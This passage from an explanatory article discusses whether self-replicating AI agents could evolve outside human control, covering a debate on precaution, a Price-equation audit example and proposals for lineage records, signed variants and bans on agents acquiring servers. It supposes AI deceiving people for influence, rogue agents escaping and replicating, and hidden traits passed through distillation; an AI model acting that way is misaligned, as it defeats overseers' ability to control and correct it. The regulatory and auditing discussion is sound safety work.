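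In their rejoinder, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle to argue that uncertainty is no reason to delay regulation when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They also argue that breeders of complex AI can test only its behavior, and that such tests could miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that an AI whose deception gave it influence over people might gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that animal breeders also judged by appearance and behavior for thousands of years. He adds that excessive precaution does harm too. In his view, it caused tens of thousands of premature deaths by holding back nuclear power, and tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness through a ban on a genetically modified rice.

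Much of the dispute is about AI that companies still control. Boudry has the stronger case there, because people decide which models to copy. His argument is less reassuring about rogue agents, which are by definition outside that control. They might start out with the helpful habits of their domesticated ancestors, but nobody would still be selecting them for those habits.

Planning by the agents would not make selection harmless either. An agent can choose what to change in its copies, but it can't decide whether a server provider deletes them or a client pays them. Variation would then be deliberate, but selection would remain largely blind, as in Lo and Zhao's model. Despite the disagreement, Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks eradicating them would be very hard. But he expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, rather than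 the end of human control.

### What lineage records could detect

Rana and Singh want regulators to know when an AI system is becoming able to evolve. They propose assessing five properties: whether it can start new instances by itself, whether its changes persist, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what access it has to browsers, cloud services and other outside systems. Developers of high-impact agents would also keep lineage records of their prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merges, reward models (which score a model's replies during training) and deployment settings.

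If these records also identified each agent's parent, an auditor could calculate both the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation. Suppose the records list 40 agents with a certain note and 40 without it. The agents with the note leave 120 copies, of which 114 keep it, and the others leave 80. The note's share rises from 50 to 57 percent. Without losses in copying, it would have reached 60 percent, so selection added 10 points and transmission subtracted 3. A count of agents before and after would show only the 7-point rise.

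Records could help auditors find every copy of a harmful note and detect horizontal transfer, for example if an adapter with the same checksum appeared in two lineages with no recent common ancestor. To measure heritability, auditors would also need to test the agents' behavior.

Changes passed on through distillation would be harder to trace. Distillation leaves no shared file, so the records would have to include the source of all training text, and even then a hidden trait could be passed on unnoticed. The proposed list also omits money and accounts. Without records of these, an auditor could attribute a lineage's success to a useful trait when the lineage was just lucky enough to be rich.

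If a developer had kept records of a rogue agent until it escaped, investigators could compare a captured copy with the last recorded version to see which files had changed. Rana and Singh also propose that developers digitally sign each agent variant and be able to revoke it. Server providers could then refuse to run altered copies, but only if they checked signatures. The proposal would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud servers or deploying themselves without supervision, which would address copying before any variant could spread.
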